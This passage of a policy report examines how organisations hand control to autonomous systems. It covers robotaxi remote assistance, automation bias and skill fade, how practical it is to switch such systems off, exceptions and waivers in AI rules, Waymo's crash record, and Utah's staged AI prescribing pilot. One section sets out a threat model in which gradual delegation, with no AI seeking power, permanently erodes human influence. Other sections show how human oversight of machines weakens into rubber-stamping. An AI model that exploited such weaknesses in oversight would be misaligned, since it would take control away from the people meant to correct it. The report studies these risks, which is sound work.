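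Nobody outside Waymo can calculate how close its remote operators are to their limit, because that depends on how often the cars request help. Senator Edward J. Markey's office reported in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the result of a US Senate inquiry, that all seven companies it asked refused to disclose how often this happens. Waymo also treats its official ratio of operators to vehicles as a trade secret, although it publishes the two numbers needed to estimate it.

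According to Human Progress, a website that writes favourably about new technology, Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles but have since relaxed the rule. Pony.ai told investors in 2025 that it was aiming for one assistant per 30 vehicles, which would be a tenth as many people for the same fleet.

California adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles in April 2026. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) lists training and licence requirements for remote assistants, but no limit on how many vehicles each may handle. Since July 2026, companies have had to answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. A limit on waiting time makes more sense than a fixed ratio of vehicles to assistants, because the number of staff a company needs depends on how often its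 vehicles get into trouble. But the 30-second limit does not cover requests from the vehicles themselves, and it was those requests that caused the backlog in San Francisco.

The new rules also require companies to report "immobilizations", but the term covers only cases where someone has to retrieve the vehicle or drive it. Waymo told KQED of 62 retrievals during the power cut, so the other 1,500 or so stops would not have counted. The Public Utilities Commission collects figures on stops of two minutes or more, but Waymo normally asks it to keep them confidential.

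Companies have different ways to prevent a shortage of operators from becoming dangerous. In its reply to Senator Markey, the self-driving truck developer Aurora (2026) said it requires its trucks to stay safe even if no operator responds, for example by pulling off the highway. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told him that it monitors how busy its operators are and makes fewer cars available if necessary. Zoox's method matches the workload to the staff, but a shortage of operators can then limit the service again. Pulling over works well for a single truck on a highway, but less well for hundreds of cars on crowded city streets.

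After the power cut, Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, argued that regulators need rules for how companies use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). A remote agent who answers quickly can still be wrong. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended after a remote agent gave the car incorrect information. All seven companies had assured Markey that their software would reject dangerous advice.

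### Why people approve a machine's mistakes

Researchers have studied the opposite error, accepting a machine's mistake, more thoroughly. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Much of the recent research comes from medicine, where experimenters can compare a doctor's answer with a known diagnosis.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI. The doctors could consult diagnostic suggestions from ChatGPT and were free to ignore them. For one randomly chosen group, the researchers inserted errors into the suggestions for three cases. This group scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the doctors who saw only correct suggestions. The experiment was small,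 and doctors might take more care with real patients. Still, the result suggests that training people to use AI does not by itself protect them from its mistakes.

For *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2025), Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology specialists to estimate the proportion of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with advice from AI, sometimes under time pressure. The advice improved accuracy overall, but in 7% of cases the specialists abandoned a correct estimate because the AI gave them a wrong one. Time pressure did not make this happen more often, though it seemed to make the resulting errors worse.

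Workload may matter more than time pressure. In a 1993 experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers perform two manual tasks in a flight simulator while watching an automated system that sometimes failed to correct engine faults. Volunteers caught 82% of these failures when the system's reliability varied, but only 33% when it stayed constant. When watching the system was their only task, they caught nearly all the failures. The volunteers were not professional pilots, but the finding suggests that supervisors may miss more failures if employers give them other work because the machines rarely need intervention.

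Experienced people are better at catching an AI's mistakes, but they still miss many. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate breast scans with suggestions that they believed came from AI. The least experienced gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. A profession that uses AI to manage with fewer experienced people may therefore become worse at noticing when the AI is wrong.

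These experiments mostly concern advice, where a person still has to make the decision. There is even less reason to expect careful checking when someone approves hundreds of instructions at once, or when a control-room operator cannot scrutinise the decisions at all, as in the British government's scenario. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno warn that supervision can become a rubber stamp in busy settings. In their view, a person's formal role matters less than having the time, information and incentives to contest the machine's proposals.

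### How skills fade

Someone who has to take over from a machine needs to be able to do its job. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why automation undermines this ability. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the rest, including stepping in when something goes wrong. But people lose skills they do not practise, and an emergency requires more skill than routine work. People are also poor at watching for rare events for long periods.

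Bainbridge observed that the automated plants of the time depended on operators who had learned their skills by running such plants manually, and that the next generation would not have that experience. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator to intervene, may require the most spending on training. Employers who automate to save labour are unlikely to want to spend more on training operators.

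Later research on airline pilots suggests that some skills fade faster than others. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that automation normally did for them, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. If this holds elsewhere, remote supervisors may lose the ability to judge when to steer a vehicle before they lose the ability to steer it.

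The best-known recent evidence comes from *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The software highlights possible adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Doctors used it for only some examinations, so the researchers could compare unaided examinations from the three months before it arrived with those from the three months after.

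| Examinations | Number of patients | Share with at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

Doctors' unaided detection rate fell by six percentage points, which would mean they found adenomas in 60 fewer patients for every 1,000 examined. The fall was still substantial after the researchers adjusted for differences such as the patients' age and sex. They suspect that doctors who get used to the software's prompts become less attentive without them.

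But the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without exposure to AI, so something else may have changed between the two periods. The centres carried out 1,382 examinations in the later period, almost three-quarters more than in the earlier one, and busier doctors may find less. Detection with AI in the later period was also below the unaided rate in the earlier one. Trials usually find that such software improves detection, so the lower rate suggests that the patients or the working conditions had changed. Three months is also a very short time for experts who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies to lose a skill. They may instead have lost a habit of close attention, which they could regain more quickly.

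The study therefore does not prove that AI made the doctors less skilled, but it gives hospitals a good reason to keep measuring how well their staff perform without AI.

### Switching off a machine and doing its work

Officials often reassure the public that they can switch a system off. That makes the system technically reversible, but it is practically reversible only if someone can then do the work. Google's cooling software was reversible in both senses because a plant that left AI control returned to its ordinary rules. England could drop its exam model in four days because teachers had already supplied grades, and YouTube could return decisions to its moderators because they had been away for only a few months.

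A town that cannot find new bus drivers might replace its 25 drivers with driverless buses as they retire. If the manufacturer later discovers a serious fault, the council can switch the buses off within minutes. But to run the service again without the software, the town would need 25 people with bus licences, someone to train them, and buses with steering wheels, which American manufacturers could leave out under the SELF DRIVE Act. If one instructor can train three people at a time and each group takes two months, the last drivers would be ready after a year and a half. The town would also have to persuade 25 people to take jobs that may disappear as soon as the manufacturer fixes the fault, when it already had trouble finding drivers before.

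The town could borrow drivers from its neighbours if they still employed any. The first town in a region to automate can therefore reverse its decision fairly easily. Reversing it becomes harder as other towns automate, even if the first town changes nothing, so a council that checked only its own arrangements would miss the growing difficulty.

A defender of the buses could reply that the drivers would have retired anyway, so without automation the town might have had no buses at all. This is a good reply if the town had really tried to recruit, because losing the driverless service would then only leave residents where they would have been without it. But by then they may have come to depend on it, for example by selling their cars or moving far from the hospital. The driverless buses also removed any reason to train new drivers, and the town might otherwise have found some later.

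Practical reversibility is a matter of degree. The town could keep five drivers and a few ordinary buses for the hospital route, at about a fifth of its old wage bill. That would be fallback capacity, meaning the people, skills and equipment needed to run a service without the autonomous system. Whether governments should require it is a question for later in this report. The five would also have to keep driving regularly, because drivers can lose the skill while still holding a licence.

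### Whether many small transfers add up to a loss of control

The town's decision might be sensible, and so might similar decisions by hospitals, grid operators and trucking companies. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that a long series of such decisions could permanently deprive people of influence over the economy, culture and the state. No AI would have to seize power or even seek it. Their argument has six premises:

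1. Economies, governments and cultures currently give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them this way partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because these systems need human work and thought.
3. If machines do the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence become weaker.
4. Where these systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively.
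5. A loss of influence in one area spreads to others, for example when companies use their wealth to shape the law.
6. If this goes far enough, people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, and may be unable to meet even their basic needs.

The second and most distinctive premise is that a government that depends on taxes from wages has a practical reason to keep its people healthy, educated and reasonably content, whatever its leaders believe. Workers can also strike. If a government instead raised most of its money from companies that ran on AI, it would need its citizens less, and a strike would stop very little.

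Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the process, because organisations that insist on close human oversight will lose to those that do not. They also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people and firms stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over. A teenager who expects buses to drive themselves will not train as a driver, so the driver shortage grows and strengthens the case for self-driving buses before the technology is ready.

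Goals unrelated to AI make the argument more plausible, partly because institutions automate separately, each for its own good reason, and nobody decides how much automation these choices should add up to. For example, a council decides on buses, a hospital on bed sensors and a regulator on grid software.

In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) argues that people would lose something essential even if AI always acted in their interests. He compares the result to conservatorship, a legal arrangement in which a guardian makes decisions for someone who cannot. He argues that as machines come to make better decisions, ignoring them will seem irrational, and people will lose the ability to decide for themselves. Many people would dispute his assumption that no benefit could make up for this loss. Airline passengers leave every decision about the flight to the pilot and do not feel less free,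 although they can choose not to fly next time.

The most direct objection to the argument is that delegation alone does not make people's loss of influence permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make this objection in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, though they accept that extensive delegation could erode people's influence. People may keep the right to decide, other ways of doing the work, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain how all of these would disappear. The example of the retired bus drivers shows how a town could lose its other ways of doing the work, but its council would still exist and could train drivers if it were willing to wait and pay.

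Another objection is that people can have influence without being economically useful. Pensioners do little paid work, yet ageing democracies spend a great deal on them, largely because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners have children who work, and live in countries whose institutions grew up around the need for workers. Oil-funded states are a closer comparison, because they can also raise money without relying on their citizens' labour. Many of them are undemocratic, which supports Kulveit and colleagues' argument. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions can apparently survive when a government depends less on its people's taxes. Norway is not a full test, however, because it still needs its people's work.

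The premise about competition also applies less to public services than to companies. A town that keeps its bus drivers may pay more, but no rival town will put it out of business. Even among companies, the one that removes people fastest does not always win. Cruise, once Waymo's main rival in San Francisco, lost its California permit in 2023 after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian 20 feet and officials accused the company of misrepresenting the crash. Its owner, General Motors, later closed the robotaxi service.

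Waymo's response to the power cut fits the argument better. As the company's fleet grew, a human check began to get in the way, and the company reduced it for a sensible reason. The studies of automation bias and fading skills also suggest that the remaining supervisors may become less able to notice mistakes. But these findings all concern people's control over particular systems, not their influence over society.

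People have so far kept the power to intervene in robotaxi services. San Francisco's elected supervisors questioned Waymo in public. They had little power to act on what they heard because the state controls most of the regulation, but that power is still held by people. The state now requires companies to answer emergency crews within 30 seconds. In China, regulators temporarily tightened controls on robotaxis after many of them failed at once in March 2026. Robotaxi companies there still added hundreds of cars that year and kept their expansion targets, according to Caixin's *China Robotaxi Firms Expand Fleets Despite Regulatory Pause* (2026).

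A few years of experience with robotaxis is too little evidence to refute an argument about whole economies over decades. Researchers could test the argument better by recording how often organisations try to withdraw an autonomous system, how long they take to restore the service without it, and how much it costs. If withdrawal became slower and more expensive every year across many unrelated services, people would be losing practical control, even if every system still had an off switch.

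## Whether these incentives outrun safety

The harder a machine is to take out of service, the more it matters what people knew about its safety when they introduced it. A shortage of workers or a climate target can tempt them to accept less evidence than they would normally want. It is hard to tell how often this happens, partly because critics who call a deployment "too fast" can mean different things.

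### Fast, premature and unsafe

A goal outruns safety when it leads people to hand control to a machine with less evidence of safety than they would otherwise have required. Suppose a council normally requires a self-driving bus to complete twelve months of trials with a driver on board, but accepts three months because half its drivers have left. The goal of keeping buses running has then outrun safety, even if the buses never hit anyone. This would not be the case if the council accepted three months because another city had already tested the same bus on similar roads, since it would have accepted that evidence without a driver shortage too.

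Saying that deployment is fast is a weaker claim than saying that these incentives outrun safety. Google gave its cooling software direct control within about two years, but it already had results from when the software only gave advice. Saying that deployment is unsafe is a stronger claim, because safety depends on how the machine performs and not on what people knew beforehand. A council that skips a check may still end up with a safe machine, and a machine that passes every usual check may still be dangerous if the checks are poor.

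Nobody can observe what a council would have required under less pressure. The best substitute is what it required before, or what similar organisations require elsewhere. Sometimes an organisation provides much of the evidence itself. In 2020, YouTube said it was accepting lower accuracy while its reviewers were at home.

### The argument and its first three premises

The case for expecting this to happen regularly has four premises:

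1. Unrelated goals bring deadlines and numerical targets.
2. Evidence of safety does not arrive on the same timetable.
3. Voters, ministers and boards judge the organisations in charge by their progress towards the goal.
4. When the goal conflicts with safety rules, the rules give way.

The premise about deadlines fits some goals better than others. Britain wants clean electricity by 2030, and Japan wants 10 million AI robots by 2040. The Japanese target creates more pressure to automate because it is a number of machines, whereas Britain can also approach its target by building power lines. Labour shortages seldom come with a deadline, and a pandemic creates urgency without a target. Governments also move deadlines. In 2023 the UK postponed its ban on new petrol cars from 2030 to 2035, and the next government restored the 2030 date.

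The premise about evidence has better support, because serious failures are rare and take a long time to count. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that self-driving cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars running day and night would take more than twelve years to drive that far. A company can get such evidence sooner only by putting many more cars on the road, which is the step the evidence was supposed to justify.

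But urgency can lead people to gather evidence faster. In 2020, governments and companies paid for large vaccine trials and began manufacturing before they had the results. They risked money to save time, but still tested the vaccines on tens of thousands of people before offering them to the public. A government that badly needs driverless buses could similarly pay for more test vehicles and inspectors.

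Organisations differ in whether they answer mainly for the policy goal. The Executive Office of the President's *Memo 25-21* (2025), in which the White House budget office sets rules for federal agencies' use of AI, requires each agency to have a chief AI officer. That officer both promotes the use of AI and decides whether to waive safeguards, which can create a conflict of interest. Many safety regulators have the opposite incentive, since the public is more likely to blame them for approving a dangerous product than for delaying a useful one. A grid operator also gets the blame for a blackout, whatever its progress on emissions.

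The people who choose a system may not be the ones it harms. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 risks from AI. The experts considered users and the general public most vulnerable, but held developers and governing bodies most responsible for reducing the risks. They also rated competition between AI developers or states among the most severe risks. The survey did not ask about labour shortages or climate targets, so it doesn't show that policies addressing them add to the danger. But it suggests another explanation for haste, because companies racing each other may cut corners whatever goal they cite.

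### Exceptions, waivers and delays in AI rules

The premise that officials set rules aside is the easiest to check, because laws usually state when and why they may do so. The European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure. Before selling one, a company must show through a conformity assessment that it meets the Act's requirements for such systems. The Act contains exceptions for several public goals, and the American memorandum also allows waivers.

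| Measure | Stated grounds | Goals it serves | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 46: use before the assessment is complete | "Exceptional reasons" of public security, health, "environmental protection" or key infrastructure | Security, health, environment | Probably none, as the main duties have not begun |
| AI Act, Article 59: reuse of personal data in supervised trials | "Substantial public interest", including health, "climate change mitigation", energy and public services | Health, climate, efficient services | None publicly known |
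| US memorandum: waiver of safeguards | Compliance would raise overall risk or be "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations" | Safety, rights, keeping agencies running | Largely undisclosed |
| EU postponement of high-risk duties | "Delayed availability of standards", late authorities, higher costs | Cheaper and simpler compliance | In force since July 2026 |

*Article 46* of the EU AI Act allows a national authority to let a company sell or use a high-risk system for a limited period while its conformity assessment continues. The authority must still conclude that the system meets the requirements, and the European Commission and other member states have 15 days to object. In an emergency that threatens lives, the police or civil protection services may start using a system before requesting permission. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and discard the results.

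Article 46 therefore requires less proof but keeps the same standard. An authority that decides early has less assurance that a system meets that standard, so permission granted to protect health or the environment would usually fit the definition of outrunning safety, although it would be legal and might be wise. A lack of workers is not among the grounds for permission, but a hospital without enough nurses could still argue that it needed a system to protect its patients' lives. The authority would then have to decide whether a long-standing shortage counted as exceptional.

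The grounds in the European Commission's *Article 59* are broader, but the article has less to do with safety. It lets developers in a "sandbox", a trial that regulators supervise, reuse personal data collected for another purpose. The developers must keep the data isolated, delete it afterwards, and not use it to make decisions about the people concerned. Even on a very generous reading, the article would not let a company put an untested system into service. Governments have until August 2027 to open their national sandboxes.

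The American waivers are broader, because an agency can use them to set aside testing before deployment, human oversight or people's right to appeal. The officer must write a risk assessment for the particular system, report the waiver to the budget office within 30 days and renew it every year. Agencies must also publish a summary of each waiver or state that they have none. A small, temporary pilot can skip the safeguards without a waiver if the officer certifies it.

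*Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) examines how four agencies were applying the memorandum. The labour department and a small agency that supervises offenders did not expect to issue any waivers, while the Department of Homeland Security and the General Services Administration had not disclosed whether they had any. The memorandum's two tests for granting a waiver are almost word for word those in the Biden administration's 2024 rules, although Langevin considers them looser, and its exemption for pilot programmes is new. An agency that has lost many staff could plausibly claim that a safeguard impedes critical operations, but there is no public evidence that any agency has done so.

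The postponement is the only one of these European measures known to have had a large effect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start of the duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that lawmakers separated the regulation from a larger package so that it would take effect before the first of these duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. It took effect six days before that date.

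The lawmakers gave way because the technical standards were late, many national authorities were not ready, and companies faced higher costs. They did not cite climate change, health or worker shortages. This supports the premise that lawmakers relax rules, though more because of administrative delay and business concerns than for unrelated goals. It also supports the premise about evidence, because lawmakers delayed the duty to prove compliance when the methods for proving it were not ready, and let companies keep selling the systems.

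The new dates may themselves encourage companies to rush. A company that starts selling software to screen job applicants in November 2027 can keep selling the same version to private employers without meeting the high-risk duties, unless it significantly changes the design. A competitor that waits until January 2028 must comply from the start. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends in August 2030.

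Clearer examples of governments relaxing rules for unrelated goals come from outside AI law. American regulators relaxed their checks on some medical software during the pandemic, though doctors still made the decisions. Japan lets some care homes that use monitoring equipment employ fewer staff, in direct response to a shortage of carers. Neither case proves that safety suffered, and Japan attached conditions. But both governments changed their rules because of an unrelated goal, and nobody has yet shown that this is why the AI Act contains its exceptions.

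### What the robotaxi record shows

Robotaxis provide the best evidence that rapid deployment can be safe. According to Waymo's *Safety Impact*, the company's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, mostly in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those of average human drivers in the same cities.

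| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo's cars were in about 180 crashes with injuries, while human drivers would have been in more than 1,000 over the same distance. Waymo's cars had about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, compared with an expected 58 for human drivers.

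These are the company's own calculations, but they rest on crash reports that federal regulators require and publish, and earlier versions have passed peer review. Kusano and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covered 56.7 million miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of automated driving systems (ADS), notes that the 2025 paper found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at junctions. It also cites an earlier paper by Kusano and colleagues, which found 80% fewer crashes with injuries over 7.1 million miles. The result has changed little while the distance has grown almost fortyfold.

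Insurance claims, which don't depend on police reports, also show this pattern. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than human drivers. Compared only with recent cars with modern driver-assistance features, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

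The human injury rate is less certain than Waymo's. Waymo raises the human rate on the assumption that 32% of crashes are never reported to the police. Without this correction, the reduction would be about three-quarters instead of 82%. The estimated human rate is also more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, while Waymo's rates in the two cities are similar. The size of the reduction in any one city therefore depends heavily on the estimate for human drivers, but these uncertainties are far too small to eliminate the reduction.

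Other limits matter more for policy. The figures for human drivers leave out motorways. They also include drunk and exhausted drivers, so they do not show how Waymo compares with a careful professional. At the national rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, only about three people would have died if humans had driven the distance Waymo has covered, which is too few for a firm conclusion about fatal crashes. Waymo's results also do not carry over to other companies' cars, let alone to trucks or care robots.

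Regulators have also found dangerous behaviour that hardly shows up in crash rates. In May 2025, Waymo recalled about 1,200 cars whose software could make them hit gates and chains. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation in October after a Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta, and Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars over that problem in December. In January 2026, NHTSA opened another investigation after a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo said the car had braked hard and was travelling at less than 6 miles per hour when it hit the child, who had minor injuries.

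These findings are compatible with the low crash rates. A car that passes a stopped school bus usually hits nobody, so cars can do this repeatedly without affecting the crash statistics. Unlike thousands of human drivers, a whole fleet can also share the same fault, though the company can then correct every car with one software update.

Waymo's record is strong evidence against the claim that its service is unsafe on average. It is less useful for judging whether the company had enough evidence when it opened the service to the public in 2020, because most of the data has come from the service since then. Robotaxis are also a weak test of whether goals unrelated to AI outrun safety, since Waymo was trying to build a business, not to fill a city's job vacancies.

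### The empty post

Comparing a machine with a human driver makes sense if a human would otherwise drive. But an employer with a vacancy may have no one to fill it, and a system that performs worse than a rested professional may still be much better than leaving the post empty.

Suppose a rural hospital needs a specialist to read urgent scans at night but can staff the post on only 70% of nights. In this invented example, the specialist misses 5 of every 100 urgent cases, and software misses 15. When nobody is on duty, the scans wait until morning, and the hospital finds the problem too late in 60 of every 100 cases.

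| Arrangement | Urgent cases missed per 100 |
|---|---|
| Specialist every night | 5 |
| Specialist on 70% of nights, software on the rest | 8 |
| Software every night | 15 |
| Specialist on 70% of nights, nobody on the rest | 21.5 |

A regulator that insisted on software as good as the specialist would leave the hospital with the worst arrangement in the table. Patients also come to harm while regulators wait for better evidence. This is the best argument for accepting less assurance when a goal is urgent.

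But a manager could use the same figures to justify too much automation. Using the software every night is better than the hospital's current arrangement, so the manager could cite the vacancy as a reason to replace the specialist altogether. That would miss nearly twice as many cases as using the software only when the post is empty, which is all the vacancy justifies.

The reasoning also fails if the hospital could have filled the post by paying a second specialist more. The software should then be compared with 5 missed cases, and the hospital has to argue that the money it saves justifies missing 3 or 10 more. Like the town's driverless buses, the software can also remove the reason to recruit, so when the specialist leaves, the hospital may end up using it every night.

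Simultaneous failures are another exception. Suppose 200 hospitals use the software and it fails at each of them on 1% of nights. If the failures are independent, about two hospitals lose it on a typical night, and nearby hospitals can read their scans. If every failure comes from a faulty update that reaches all 200, they all lose it on the same night, about once every hundred nights. The average number of failures is the same, but no hospital can cover for another. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike caused a similar failure in July 2024, disabling about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many in hospitals and airports.

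Finally, an unfilled job is not always dangerous. If nobody is available to drive a truck, the freight waits and nobody gets hurt on the road. A driverless truck would deliver the freight but expose other road users to a new risk. Comparing it with a parked truck would count the benefit to the customer and ignore that risk. The BUILD America bill avoids this by requiring driverless trucks to be at least as safe as those with human drivers.

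### Why grids moved slowly and emergency measures moved fast

Pressing goals do not always override safety. Climate targets have put electricity grids under strong pressure to automate for years, yet engineers still schedule Britain's power stations largely by hand. By contrast, YouTube and England's exam regulator gave software much more power within weeks or months of the start of the pandemic.

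Legal liability does not explain this well. After a power cut affected about 1.1 million British customers in August 2019, three energy companies paid a total of £10.5 million. That is roughly £10 per customer, a small penalty for firms of their size. Liability may matter more for robotaxis, because an injured pedestrian can sue one identifiable company for a large sum.

A strong regulator is not enough either, because it can quickly authorise delegation for a whole country as well as slow it down. Britain's energy industry has a strong regulator in Ofgem, but England's exam regulator designed the grading model itself, and the American medical regulator chose to relax its checks. Some of the caution in energy seems to come from the industry. Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab* (2026) reports that companies and experts at a July workshop agreed that AI "should support decisions, not make them". They were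 discussing large investments, not the minute-by-minute control of a grid, and their views are not Ofgem's policy.

The visibility of failure better explains how much freedom software gets. Everyone notices a blackout within seconds and knows whom to blame, while a wrongly deleted video affects few people and a moderator can restore it. Within the energy industry, car charging and the control room face the same climate target, but software has much more freedom in car charging, where a mistake does far less harm. The exam model does not fit this pattern, since its failures were certain to be visible on results day.

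The grid could still be run the old way, which probably mattered more. Its engineers were still working, so the operator could test new software for years while they kept the grid running. YouTube had sent its reviewers home and England had cancelled its exams, so both needed a replacement and had little time to gather evidence. Technical difficulty also held grids back, and there are too few cases to separate these causes.

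If unfilled jobs are the main reason for adopting autonomous machines, sectors that are cautious today may not stay that way. Britain's grid operator can wait for evidence because it has been recruiting engineers for its control room, but a town whose last bus drivers are about to retire has much less time.

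## How governance can account for delegation adopted for other reasons

A town's transport officials would decide whether to buy driverless buses, and their job is to keep buses running. The people who write rules for AI usually work elsewhere, often in a digital or science ministry, and their rules apply later. The main duties in the EU AI Act, for example, fall on companies that sell high-risk systems and organisations that use them. By the time anyone has to comply, a ministry may already have set a target for driverless buses, and the local college may have closed its course for drivers.

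Regulators who apply AI rules also do not consider whether a service needs a machine to make decisions at all. They judge only whether a particular system is good enough for its intended use. The choice to use a machine is up to the ministry responsible for transport, health, labour or energy, and few ministries have any duty to consider whether one is needed. Japan's government, for instance, encouraged care homes to rely on sensors by changing a staffing ratio, which would not normally appear in a law about AI.

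Governments can narrow this gap by handing over control in stages, writing rules for a whole sector, examining delegation when they set a goal, or limiting how long a permission lasts and how much a service may depend on a machine. Versions of all these remedies already exist, though governments designed some for other purposes.

### Staged autonomy: acne prescriptions in Utah

Staged autonomy is a remedy for handing over control without enough assurance. People transfer control in steps, and each step depends on evidence from the one before. Utah is trying this with Nolla Health, a company whose AI began prescribing acne treatments there on 5 October 2026. Patients pay $4.99 a month, provide their medical history and upload photographs of their faces, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. The software then recommends a treatment. ASCO AI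 in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the software can choose only from preapproved topical treatments and does not treat children or severe acne.

Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out.
2. Up to the 500th patient, the software issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them afterwards.
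3. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

In other accounts, from ASCO AI in Oncology and KSL, the second stage has 500 patients of its own. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a stricter first stage, in which two physicians independently approve each prescription. To move on, a company must show that the physicians agreed with the software at least 95% of the time, and that the software never missed a "hard stop", such as pregnancy, that should have made it refer the patient to a person. The office's final stage is looser than the one in the press reports, with monthly samples of at least 10% of prescriptions.

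In the terms used earlier, the pilot's first stage is approval. The pilot then skips supervision, because nobody watches the software as it prescribes. A daily review still gives a physician some control, since a patient who has used the wrong cream for a day can usually stop without much harm. Daily review would be useless for a decision that takes effect at once, such as turning a steering wheel.

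### What the reviews can catch

Suppose one prescription in a hundred is wrong and the errors occur at random. A physician who checks n prescriptions then has a probability of 1 − 0.99ⁿ of coming across at least one error. Physicians can overlook errors, especially when they expect the software to be right, so the last column of the table assumes they notice only half.

| Prescriptions checked | Chance of meeting an error | Chance of noticing one, if physicians miss half |
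|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 5% |
| 50 | 39% | 22% |
| 100 | 63% | 39% |
| 300 | 95% | 78% |
| 500 | 99% | 92% |

Software with this error rate would therefore have a 37% chance of getting through the first 100 patients without a mistake. It would almost certainly meet the 95% requirement, which allows five disagreements in 100. The requirement is better at stopping much worse software. If physicians disagreed with 10% of its choices, the software would have only about a 6% chance of passing on 100 cases. A disagreement is not always an error, because two competent doctors may prefer different creams.

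The final stage is weaker. If Nolla issued 100 prescriptions a week and a physician checked ten of them, the chance of finding an error in any one week would be about 10%. It would take 30 weeks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one, and by then about 30 patients would have received a wrong prescription. With 1,000 prescriptions and 100 checks a week, it would take only three weeks, but about 30 patients would still be affected. If physicians noticed only half the errors they checked, it would take 60 weeks at the lower volume, which is longer than the pilot.

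In addition to the random samples, Nolla asks patients about their progress every week and refers those who do not improve to a clinician, which should reveal some mistakes that a sample would miss. The state also requires companies to report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and all prescriptions then go back to physicians for review. But these safeguards can miss a patient who is recovering slowly on a second-best cream, because that patient has no reason to complain.

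Better evidence would take little extra work in this case. Extending the first stage from 100 patients to 300 would raise the chance of encountering an error that occurs in 1% of cases from 63% to 95%. The reviews would take about 33 physician-hours in total if two physicians each spent five minutes on every additional prescription.

Utah already demands more from another company, Legion Health, whose AI renews existing prescriptions for depression and anxiety. According to a briefing by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, a physician must approve the first 250 renewals beforehand and review the next 1,000 afterwards. The AI must reach more than 98% agreement with physicians in the first group and more than 99% in the second. Software that physicians disagreed with 1% of the time would fail the test on 1,000 cases slightly more than half the time, so that test can distinguish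 good software from very good software. Renewals are simpler than first prescriptions, but psychiatric drugs can do more harm than acne creams, and doctors are more likely to differ over a first treatment. These are sensible reasons for different thresholds, but they do not explain why the acne pilot should check so few cases.

### Whether Utah is short of doctors

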